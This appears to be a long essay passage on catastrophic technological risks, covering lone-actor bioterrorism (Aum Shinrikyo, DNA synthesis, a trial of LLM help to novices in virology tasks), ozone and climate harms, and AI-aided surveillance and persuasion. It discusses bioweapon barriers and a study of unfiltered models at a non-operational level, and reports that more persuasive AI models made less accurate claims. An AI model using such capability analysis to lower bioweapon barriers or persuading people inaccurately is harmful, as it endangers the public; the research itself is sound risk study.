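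Sotos also describes an earlier model by Cooper, in which each of 10 billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills half of humanity. Cooper's population lasts 8,000 years on average before it falls below 4,000 people. But these odds imply about a thousand attacks in the first year, so civilization would collapse almost at once, and most of the 8,000 years would belong to a small remnant with few people left to attack it. Bostrom's lower threshold of devastation is therefore more useful here than extinction.

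### Persson and Savulescu's argument

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu came to a similar worry through the ethics of human enhancement. In 2008 they argued that drugs, implants or genetic changes that made people more intelligent would be dangerous unless people also became much more moral. The argument has five steps:

1. It is easier to harm people than to help them to the same degree. On almost any day a driver could kill several pedestrians, but few drivers ever get a chance to save that many lives.
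2. Scientific progress increases both powers and gives them to more people, so the power to harm pulls further ahead.
3. In any large population, a few people will want to do terrible harm.
4. The worst possible harm would make worthwhile life on earth impossible forever, and no benefit could compensate for that.
5. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, and would therefore make such a catastrophe more likely.

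They concluded that moral enhancement is urgent, by biological means if safe ones can be found. Until it arrives, they argued, there is a reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement.

Few people would deny the third step, which is close to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, but the second is more doubtful. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and science made it possible to eradicate it, which did more good than any weapon has so far done harm. But eradication took many people years of work and needed the cooperation of nearly every government, whereas one person might be able to release a disease. So the second step seems more plausible as a claim about what one person can do than as a claim about the total effect of science.

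Critics have mostly attacked the conclusion. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, replies that holding back is also dangerous. The philosopher John Harris objects that the proposal would delay life-saving research. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that it would also threaten moral enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu want first. Safe moral enhancement would presumably require much new neuroscience and genetics. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two kinds of enhancement can be separated. Someone who gets better at foreseeing an action's consequences may also get better at judging whether it is right.

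Bostrom's arithmetic raises a more practical problem for moral enhancement, which would have to work on almost everyone if a single attacker could devastate civilization. The people most willing to commit mass murder are probably the least likely to volunteer, so a voluntary program that made most people kinder might do a lot of good without reducing this risk very much.

### Cheap DNA and rebuilt viruses

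DNA synthesis is the clearest example of a technology that lets more people obtain destructive means. Around 2000, companies charged several dollars for each letter of a custom-made gene. Twenty years later the price was often below ten cents. Scientists in most countries can order DNA online, and small machines now let some laboratories make short pieces themselves. Nearly all of this DNA goes into medicine, agriculture and basic research. Some suppliers screen their orders for dangerous sequences.

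Researchers have also used synthetic DNA to bring back viruses that no longer existed in nature. In 2005 American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed perhaps 50 million people. They wanted to learn why it had been so deadly. In 2018 a Canadian team published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox believed to be extinct, as a step toward a better vaccine. A virus that has disappeared from nature may therefore not be gone for good if somebody has recorded its genome.

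Neither result shows that a beginner could do the same, because the scientists were experienced virologists with well-equipped laboratories and expert colleagues. But every technique they used has since become cheaper, and a virus that spreads from person to person requires much less of an attacker than a bomb does. Sotos mentions a precedent from 1977, when an influenza strain that had probably survived only in a laboratory caused a worldwide pandemic. Nobody seems to have intended the pandemic, but the strain's descendants circulated for about thirty years.

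### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the most extensive biological weapons program known outside any government. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarizes what researchers learned from long interviews with the cult's senior members, some of whom were on death row. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues based their 2012 report, *Aum Shinrikyo*, on these interviews, and Bleek worked on that report at an early stage.

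Aum began as a yoga studio in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse, and after a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election he decided to bring one about. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and was spending millions of dollars on weapons. The head of its biological program had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology. Another senior member was a physician.

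They tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and released large quantities of what they had made in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The supposed toxin didn't harm mice that received it or, reportedly, a member who fell into a production tank and nearly drowned. The authorities didn't notice the toxin attacks. After the cult sprayed its anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings, neighbors complained of the smell and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

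Bleek thinks that Aum probably never had a harmful form of either germ. Even if it had, he expects it would have failed later, because its members did several other steps badly. The virologist in charge had little practical experience with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," said Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, when he presented the first edition of his report, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He added that making chemical weapons is more like following a recipe for someone with the right training. Aum did make the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it in the subway attack.

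Asahara eventually suspected that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek doubts that the US government intended this. But the warnings did influence at least one other group, al-Qaeda. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then its deputy leader, wrote that the organization had become interested in such weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

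It is hard to judge how much comfort to take from Aum's failure. The cult was strikingly incompetent. Its members had also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and they quickly lost interest when a project became difficult. Bleek warns that a later group may be less inept. He also points out that repeated failure did not discourage Aum, and that its leaders grew bolder because they went unpunished for earlier crimes.

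In the other well-known case, somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators in 2001, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, but he died before any trial, and some experts doubt the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker had professional skill, unlike the cult's amateurs, and already had access to the material, so he needed only a motive.

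After the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, prominent people predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back on these predictions after about a quarter of a century. About thirty years after the attack, still no terrorist has killed thousands of people with a biological weapon. The forecasts were wrong about the timing, but this record is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Under the 3/*n* rule, thirty years without such an attack exclude only a yearly chance above about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, and biotechnology has changed a great deal since 1995.

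### Skill and organization as barriers

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that we should expect failures like Aum's. She thinks the main obstacle to making biological weapons is getting people to acquire skill, share it and work together, rather than a shortage of information or equipment. She made the argument in an article and in the 2014 book, which is based partly on interviews with scientists from the American and Soviet programs.

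Part of her case is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Researchers constantly adapt procedures and seldom record the changes, and small differences can ruin work with living organisms. A specialist in one area of biology can't easily move to another, as Aum's virologist found when working with bacteria.

Secret weapons programs are also hard to manage. Scientists solve problems faster when they work close together, trust their superiors and talk freely, but managers of secret programs choose people for loyalty, separate teams so that nobody knows too much, and punish failure, which encourages false reports. In Iraq, the regime replaced professional scientists with members of the ruling party. The Soviet Union spent heavily and produced large stocks of dangerous germs, but its scientists worked under rigid central plans and sometimes faked results. Even the United States, with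 open universities and plenty of money, worked for almost three decades without producing a biological weapon that suited its armed forces.

Most reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) found this persuasive. The political scientist Jacques Hymans called the idea of a lone terrorist making a weapon of mass destruction in a basement a Hollywood fantasy. But he also made the most serious objection, which is that the book never defines success. An army wants a weapon it can aim, store and use without infecting its own troops, but somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible doesn't need these features. Failure to produce a good military weapon is therefore weak evidence that mass murder is hard.

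Hymans gives the example of the 1979 accident in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where anthrax escaped from a military plant. He writes that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing toward the town. Yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley dates large-scale Soviet tests of an anthrax weapon to the late 1980s, so by her military standard the program was still struggling years after this near-catastrophe.

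Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, questioned what the Soviet program shows about genetic engineering, since it had so many problems that he wondered how it produced anything useful. Its disappointing results with modified germs may therefore reflect bad management and be a poor guide to what a well-run laboratory could do. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, asked whether the argument would still hold after CRISPR, a precise method of editing DNA that appeared as the book was nearing completion. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley remained confident in her argument. George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, summarized her view that even AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools create new problems that require new expertise.

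She has strong historical evidence that information and money alone have repeatedly failed to produce biological weapons, so counting everyone who can read a scientific paper would greatly exaggerate *N*. The evidence is a weaker guide to the future, because engineers keep turning skilled manual work into services and machines that other people can use. Motive might also limit the danger, even without a technical barrier. Philip Egert, another reviewer, observed that a terrorist group would gain little from years of difficult laboratory work when it might drown half a million people by destroying a dam with ordinary explosives. That reasoning wouldn't deter someone who specifically wanted a pandemic.

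### Whether AI makes up for lack of skill

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do very well on written tests of biological knowledge and can answer questions at any hour, so they might replace some of the teaching a beginner would get from an experienced colleague. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

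The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run without the safety filters that usually block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that together represented the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus involved was harmless. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

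The main outcome was completing the core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Access to AI produced no measurable benefit on this measure, but the result is very uncertain because so few people finished. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

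Hong's team planned the trial expecting 19 percent of people to finish without AI and 40 percent with it. Far fewer did, and at those lower rates the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favored AI slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in growing human cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses more of the data than the main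 comparison, but it is weaker evidence because they chose it after seeing the data.

The models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analyzing DNA sequences, and beginners may have been unable to spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing how an expert does something. People who used AI more heavily were not clearly more successful. This all fits the view that practical skill matters more than information.

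One result fits that view less well. More than half the people without AI learned to keep human cells alive, which experts had expected to be difficult because researchers traditionally learn it from a mentor. Some tacit knowledge is apparently easier to learn alone than experts thought.

The trial was easier than a real attempt would be, because Hong and colleagues provided a complete laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, each had a representative on the advisory board that commented on the design and approved publication. These funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

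The result will also soon be out of date. Developers have since replaced the models in the trial with more capable ones, and Hong's team warns against treating the findings as a worst case. They mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer mistakes in sequence analysis, one of the main weaknesses they observed. Future users will probably also be better at getting help from AI. A low success rate in 2025 therefore gives little assurance about 2026, and only another trial of the same kind could show how much has changed.

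A trial that assigns tasks to paid volunteers also can't measure how many people AI would encourage to try. Suppose AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and, by making the work look manageable, led ten times as many people to attempt it. The expected number of successes would be fourteen times as high, mostly because of the additional attempts.

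## Harm from useful inventions that everyone adopts

An invention can do enormous damage when billions of people use it for ordinary reasons, such as keeping food cold or getting to work. Climate change follows this pattern, which Bostrom calls a Type-2b vulnerability. He defines it as one where, in the semi-anarchic default condition, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect would devastate civilization.

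Useful inventions can cause harm without malice or a race when many people adopt them. Climate change is a problem because driving cars and cutting down trees appeal to people with normal motives, so far more than a tiny fraction of those able to do these things do them.

### Why small harms add up

Suppose an act gives the person who does it a benefit *b* and causes total damage *c*, which falls equally on *N* people. The person bears only *c*/*N* of the damage, so the act pays whenever *b* is larger than *c*/*N*. But if everybody does it, each person gains *b* and loses *c*. Everyone therefore ends up worse off, even though each person chose sensibly, when

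*c*/*N* < *b* < *c*

If an act gives one person a $100 benefit and does $500 of damage shared equally among 8 billion people, that person bears less than a ten-millionth of a dollar of the damage. If all 8 billion people act, each gains $100 and loses $500.

Bostrom imagines an act open to almost everyone that saves each person a fraction of their yearly income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population does it. Few people would do it if it saved them nothing. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent, which is under $300 for someone who earns $30,000 a year, might be enough to tempt half the population.

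His evidence is how little most people give to global charity. He admits that the comparison may mislead, because people might sacrifice much more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to do good. Another reason for doubt is that most people pay far more than 1 percent of their income in taxes, partly because they expect others to pay too and partly because the law requires it. The guess is plausible for people acting alone without any rules, but a government could make the act unprofitable with a modest fine.

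Moral persuasion would help less. If people became altruistic enough to forgo gains of up to 2 percent instead of up to 1 percent, they would avert disaster only where the gain lay between those figures, which Bostrom expects to be a fairly narrow range of cases.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Household refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulfur dioxide, and leaks of these gases sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley of General Motors and his colleagues found a safer alternative in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic. Midgley demonstrated both properties to an audience of chemists in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

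Manufacturers later put CFCs into air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronics. By 1974 the world was producing about a million tons a year. The British scientist James Lovelock had already detected one of them in the air all the way from Britain to Antarctica, and in 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that it posed "no conceivable hazard".

The chemist Sherwood Rowland wondered where the gas would eventually go. As Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, explained, most gases leave the lower atmosphere because sunlight breaks them up, rain washes them out or other chemicals oxidize them. None of this happens to CFCs, so they drift upward for decades. In the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light finally splits them and releases chlorine atoms, which react with ozone:

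Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they are stable, but that stability also allowed them to reach the ozone layer. A chlorine atom released there is free again after a two-step reaction that destroys ozone, so it can destroy perhaps 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction traps it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

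Rowland and Mario Molina published this prediction in 1974. They had sent a draft to the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen in Stockholm. ESA's *Paul J. Crutzen* recounts that he immediately modeled how much ozone continued CFC use would destroy. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978, but other uses grew and world production stayed at about a million tons a year until 1990.

Scientists were unsure how much ozone would be lost. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual loss of about 7 percent. It raised the estimate to more than 16 percent in 1979, then lowered it to only 2 to 4 percent in 1984. But the next year, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen to little more than half its level of the early 1970s.

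The loss was much larger than anyone had calculated. Ice clouds in the very cold air over Antarctica turn inactive chlorine compounds into reactive ones, and the models had left out these reactions. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, the lowest reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units (the usual measure of ozone) in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* for the 1995 chemistry award, which Crutzen, Molina and Rowland shared, the international negotiations gained real urgency only after Farman's discovery.

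Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before an expedition to Antarctica confirmed that chlorine was destroying the ozone. The first version required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments ended production almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere. Every country has ratified the treaty, and Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026) reports that countries have now phased out 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

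Recovery is slow because the gases already in the air last so long. One of the main CFCs has an average lifetime of about 100 years, so about 61 percent of it (e^(−50/100)) remains 50 years after emissions stop. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 international assessment, as quoted in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from WMO, the UN's weather agency. The full report of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year.

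Ozone loss in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. In 2025, the ozone missing over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole, at 10.5 million square miles, was the seventh largest in 48 years because unusually strong polar winds kept the air cold. The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), calculates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. The same report puts recovery in the 2070s, somewhat later than the 2022 assessment did.

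### If the compounds had contained bromine

In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) imagined that industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine belongs to the same chemical family as chlorine, but each atom destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in harmless compounds, while the corresponding bromine compounds break apart easily.

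Crutzen thought that if industry had used bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole over the whole world, in every season, by the 1970s, probably before chemists had the knowledge to identify the cause or the instruments to study it. Nobody had thought about what chlorine or bromine would do to the stratosphere before the 1970s, so industry did not choose chlorine out of caution. The abstract of a later talk by Crutzen, *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*, says that mankind was "very lucky".

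The alternative history is somewhat plausible, because manufacturers did make bromine compounds called halons for fire extinguishers. But bromine is scarcer and heavier than chlorine, and its compounds tend to be less stable, so they would have been a poor choice for most refrigerators and spray cans. A worldwide loss of ozone would also have been easier to notice than a seasonal one over Antarctica. But researchers took about two years after 1985 to find the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. They knew less in the 1970s, so they would presumably have taken longer then, while ozone kept disappearing.

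In a different counterfactual, Bostrom imagines that industry used CFCs, which are also powerful greenhouse gases, on a far larger scale, with climate effects that might have been severe but long delayed. He prefers this to a story about carbon dioxide because the air contained about ten times as much carbon dioxide in the Cambrian period as it does today, and complex life might never have evolved if the climate were extremely sensitive to it. There is no similar evidence from the distant past about CFCs, because they are synthetic.

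### Why carbon dioxide is harder to control

Bostrom's main illustration of a Type-2b vulnerability is a worse version of global warming, in which the same emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3. The problem could also be worse if fossil fuels were cheaper and more plentiful, if clean energy were harder to develop, or if the warming were barely noticeable at first and then abrupt. The real climate problem has the same structure but is probably less severe than his threshold for devastation.

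The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, estimated fossil-fuel emissions of carbon dioxide at about 38 billion tons in 2025, the highest yet. Clearing land added about 4 billion more. The air now contains about 425 parts per million of carbon dioxide, up from about 280 before industrialization.

| | CFCs | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly amount | About 1 million tons before the treaty | About 38 billion tons from fossil fuels |
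| Source | A small number of chemical companies | Almost every household, firm and country |
| Economic role | Useful ingredient in certain products | Waste from about four fifths of the world's energy supply |
| Replacement | Other chemicals, often in similar machines | New power plants, vehicles, heating and industrial processes |

CFCs were much easier to control because few companies made them. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it had some prospect of selling substitutes. American officials also calculated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, because the cuts were cheap and would prevent many skin cancers. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change.

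Governments have much weaker incentives to cut carbon dioxide. Suppose each ton does $200 of damage worldwide, 10 percent of it in one country. If that country considers only its own interests, it will pay at most $20 to avoid a ton, although the world would benefit from any cut that costs less than $200. Even China, which emits about a third of the total, can't solve the problem alone.

Intensive surveillance would not help much with either gas. Bostrom points out that dangerous emissions take time to build up, so governments can punish polluters afterward and tolerate a few who escape. In the case of CFCs, scientists reported in 2018 that the concentration of one of them was falling too slowly, and they later traced much of the excess to illegal production in eastern China, most of which had stopped by 2019. The difficult part is getting enough countries to adopt strict rules.

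Climate policy has reduced projected warming. Bostrom cited typical forecasts of 3 to 4.5°C of warming between 2000 and 2100 without significant action. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C above the preindustrial level, which was cooler than in 2000. But temperatures will keep rising until emissions fall almost to zero, because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

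### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge explained why such harm is hard to prevent. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

CFCs are a good example of an invention whose harm was hard to foresee. Midgley's team had no way of foreseeing the damage in 1928, and more than forty years passed before anyone did. CFCs are a weaker example of an invention that is hard to replace once its harm is known, because countries replaced them within about a decade of agreeing to do so. People had come to depend on refrigeration, but they didn't care which gas it used.

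Serious warnings about carbon dioxide came early, but the world already depended on coal. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by 5 or 6°C, although he thought warming would be pleasant. Von Neumann mentioned in his 1955 essay that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Yearly emissions have since grown roughly fivefold. For most of that time, the cost of alternatives and the unequal distribution of costs and benefits were bigger obstacles to cutting emissions than ignorance was.

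Collingridge's dilemma describes a common tendency, but its timing varies. Its severity depends on how early somebody notices the harm and how easily people can replace its cause. Collingridge recommended technologies that are easy to correct or abandon, and routine measurement can reveal harm sooner. For example, the British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone had a particular reason to expect a hole in the ozone layer.

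### Lower infant mortality and overpopulation

The mildest of Bostrom's examples, overpopulation caused by lower infant mortality, seemed likely in the mid-twentieth century. In a hypothetical population where each woman has six children and a third of the children die young, four survive to replace two parents, so the population doubles each generation. If medicine cuts those deaths to 5 percent and women still have six children, 5.7 survive and the population nearly triples. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

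The world's population did grow fast, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 8 billion today. But women worldwide now have about 2.2 children each, down from about five in the 1960s. More than one child in five died before the age of five in 1950, compared with fewer than one in 25 now, and parents who expect their children to live tend to have fewer. Girls' education, contraception and city life also helped lower birth rates, and researchers disagree about how much each factor mattered. The UN expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

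Food production grew even faster. Starting in the 1960s, farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted new varieties of wheat and rice that produced far more grain when they had enough fertilizer and water. World cereal harvests have more than tripled since 1961 on only slightly more land, and the food supply per person has risen from about 2,200 to nearly 3,000 calories a day. More than 600 million people are still undernourished, but poverty and war now cause more hunger than any worldwide shortage of food.

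Bostrom presented overpopulation as a risk and made no forecast, so these figures don't refute him. His concern that a larger population could harm the environment holds up fairly well, since 8 billion people clear more land and emit more carbon dioxide than 3.5 billion would at the same standard of living. The predictions of mass famine failed because they treated birth rates and crop yields as nearly fixed. The direct effect of better medicine was easy to predict, but the harm depended on how parents, farmers and plant breeders responded over the next fifty years.

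Fear of overpopulation also caused harm. India sterilized about 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure or by force, and China restricted most urban couples to one child for 35 years. Both countries now have birth rates below the level that keeps a population stable, and China's government is trying to raise its rate. A confident forecast of indirect harm can therefore be dangerous if governments respond with measures that are hard to undo.

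### Whether progress solves the problems it causes

The economist Julian Simon concluded from this history that further progress usually solves the problems that progress creates. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) he argued that a shortage raises prices, which encourages people to look for new supplies and substitutes, and that society often ends up better off than if the shortage had never occurred. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) the physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that, with the right knowledge, people can solve any problem whose solution the laws of physics allow.

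Simon bet Ehrlich in 1980 that five metals would be cheaper ten years later, after inflation. All five were, and Ehrlich paid him $576.07. Simon was partly lucky, because later researchers found that Ehrlich would have won in more than half of the ten-year periods since 1900. The record on food supports Simon's view better, as do solar panels, whose price fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s.

But the argument from prices works badly for Type-2b harms. A metal's price rises when it becomes scarce, whereas nobody owned the ozone layer or charged for damaging it. DuPont largely stopped its research on CFC substitutes around 1980, when new American regulation began to look unlikely, and restarted it when an international agreement looked possible. Chemists could find the substitutes, but companies had little reason to pay for the work until governments threatened to act.

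Solutions can also bring new problems. CFCs were themselves a solution to poisonous refrigerants. Their main replacements, hydrofluorocarbons, don't harm ozone, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments agreed to cut these too, and WMO expects this agreement, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Some of the newest refrigerants break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water, and scientists disagree about how much harm it does. So far, each change has replaced a serious danger with a smaller or more manageable one, which on balance supports Simon's view.

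The optimistic view depends most on having enough time. Countries need years to negotiate an agreement, and Bostrom warns that a danger might become obvious to everyone only after it is too late to prevent. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's prediction and the Montreal Protocol, and CFCs did their damage slowly enough for the treaty to work. If industry had used bromine compounds instead, as in Crutzen's scenario, the ozone layer would already have been failing at the start of those thirteen years.

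## Surveillance, persuasion and the power to control people

Governments ended nearly all CFC production because they could find out what companies were doing and make them stop. The same ability can keep a cruel government in power. Bostrom's definition of a development hazard includes this ability under organizational capabilities, because knowledge about people and institutions can strengthen whoever governs them. His worst case is a permanent totalitarian state, possibly a worldwide one.

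The engineers who improve face recognition may only want to make phones easier to unlock. Bostrom points out that a trustworthy government may build a database that a worse one inherits. A modern Stalin could look through citizens' old emails and search queries, including those from before his rise, when his enemies had less reason to be careful.

### Why earlier totalitarian regimes ended

An ordinary dictatorship mostly demands obedience, while a totalitarian one tries to remake people and control nearly every part of their lives. In his chapter "The totalitarian threat" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why totalitarian regimes have been short-lived. The Nazis ruled for less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Even so, by the estimates Caplan uses, totalitarian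 governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

Caplan thinks these regimes could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only through military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died and stayed secure in power even while millions starved. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

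According to Caplan, those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see other countries. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and they noticed that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can close its borders, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbors can overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem, because it would have no neighbors. Caplan therefore regards world government as the most dangerous political development.

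Few cases exist to test this on, and Caplan treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. North Korea has isolated itself and passed power from father to son twice. It is far poorer than South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion unlikely, so isolation may work for longer than Caplan expected.

Research on East Germany also complicates Caplan's account. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared East Germans who could receive West German television with people around Dresden, where the signal was too weak. Those who could receive it were more satisfied with communist rule, probably because the programs entertained them. But they were ordinary citizens, and Caplan's argument is mainly about officials.

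### What a ruler has to do to last

| Task | Older method | Technique that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Find opponents | Informers, opened mail | Cameras, face recognition, automated reading of messages |
| Foresee unrest | Police reports | Statistical prediction of protests |
| Win people over | Propaganda | Conversations with persuasive AI |
| Keep soldiers and officials obedient | Privileges and purges | Machines that do their work |
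| Survive a change of leader | A hand-picked heir | Tests of loyalty, longer lives |

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 180,000 informers, or roughly one in every sixty East Germans. Software can now do part of the work of finding opponents far more cheaply.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether face recognition helps the Chinese government. They used records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. They found that local authorities bought more face recognition after unrest in their area.

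It was harder to show that the purchases worked, because places that buy more cameras may differ in other ways. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how many people come out to protest. Weather that favored protest led to less unrest where the authorities had already bought more of the technology. The contracts also helped companies innovate. The economists conclude that "AI innovation entrenches the regime", whose spending in turn stimulates further innovation (quoted in MIT News, 2023).

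This is good evidence that face recognition can reduce protest, but it doesn't show that the government would otherwise have fallen. The records also come from news reports, so they miss protests that nobody covered. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against COVID restrictions despite the cameras. The police traced some of them afterward, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

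**Foreseeing unrest.** In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. The shah fled five months later. The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the people who start them, because people who dislike a government hide their views until enough others have shown theirs.

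Suppose each of ten people will protest once a certain number of others are already protesting, and those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The person with 0 goes out alone and nobody follows. But if a small change in private feelings means that one of the people who needed two others now needs only one, that person joins, then the next, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

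A ruler who could read everyone's private messages might notice such a change in time. But people who know they are being watched write more carefully, so the ruler learns less from their messages.

A ruler who could change people's minds would need less force. The June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI systems had persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations matter because it is easier for people to tell a researcher that they have changed their minds than to give away money.

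*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes an earlier set of experiments by Hackenburg and another team, in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Models became up to 51 percent more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27 percent more persuasive when given better instructions. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

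Persuasion that works in an experiment may not work in politics, because participants in experiments have agreed to take part and pay attention. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Rival campaigns and strong party loyalties make voters hard to persuade. A dictator can silence rivals, so his propaganda might work better than an American candidate's, but citizens may also trust it less. Nobody has shown that AI can keep a population loyal for years to a government that treats its people badly.

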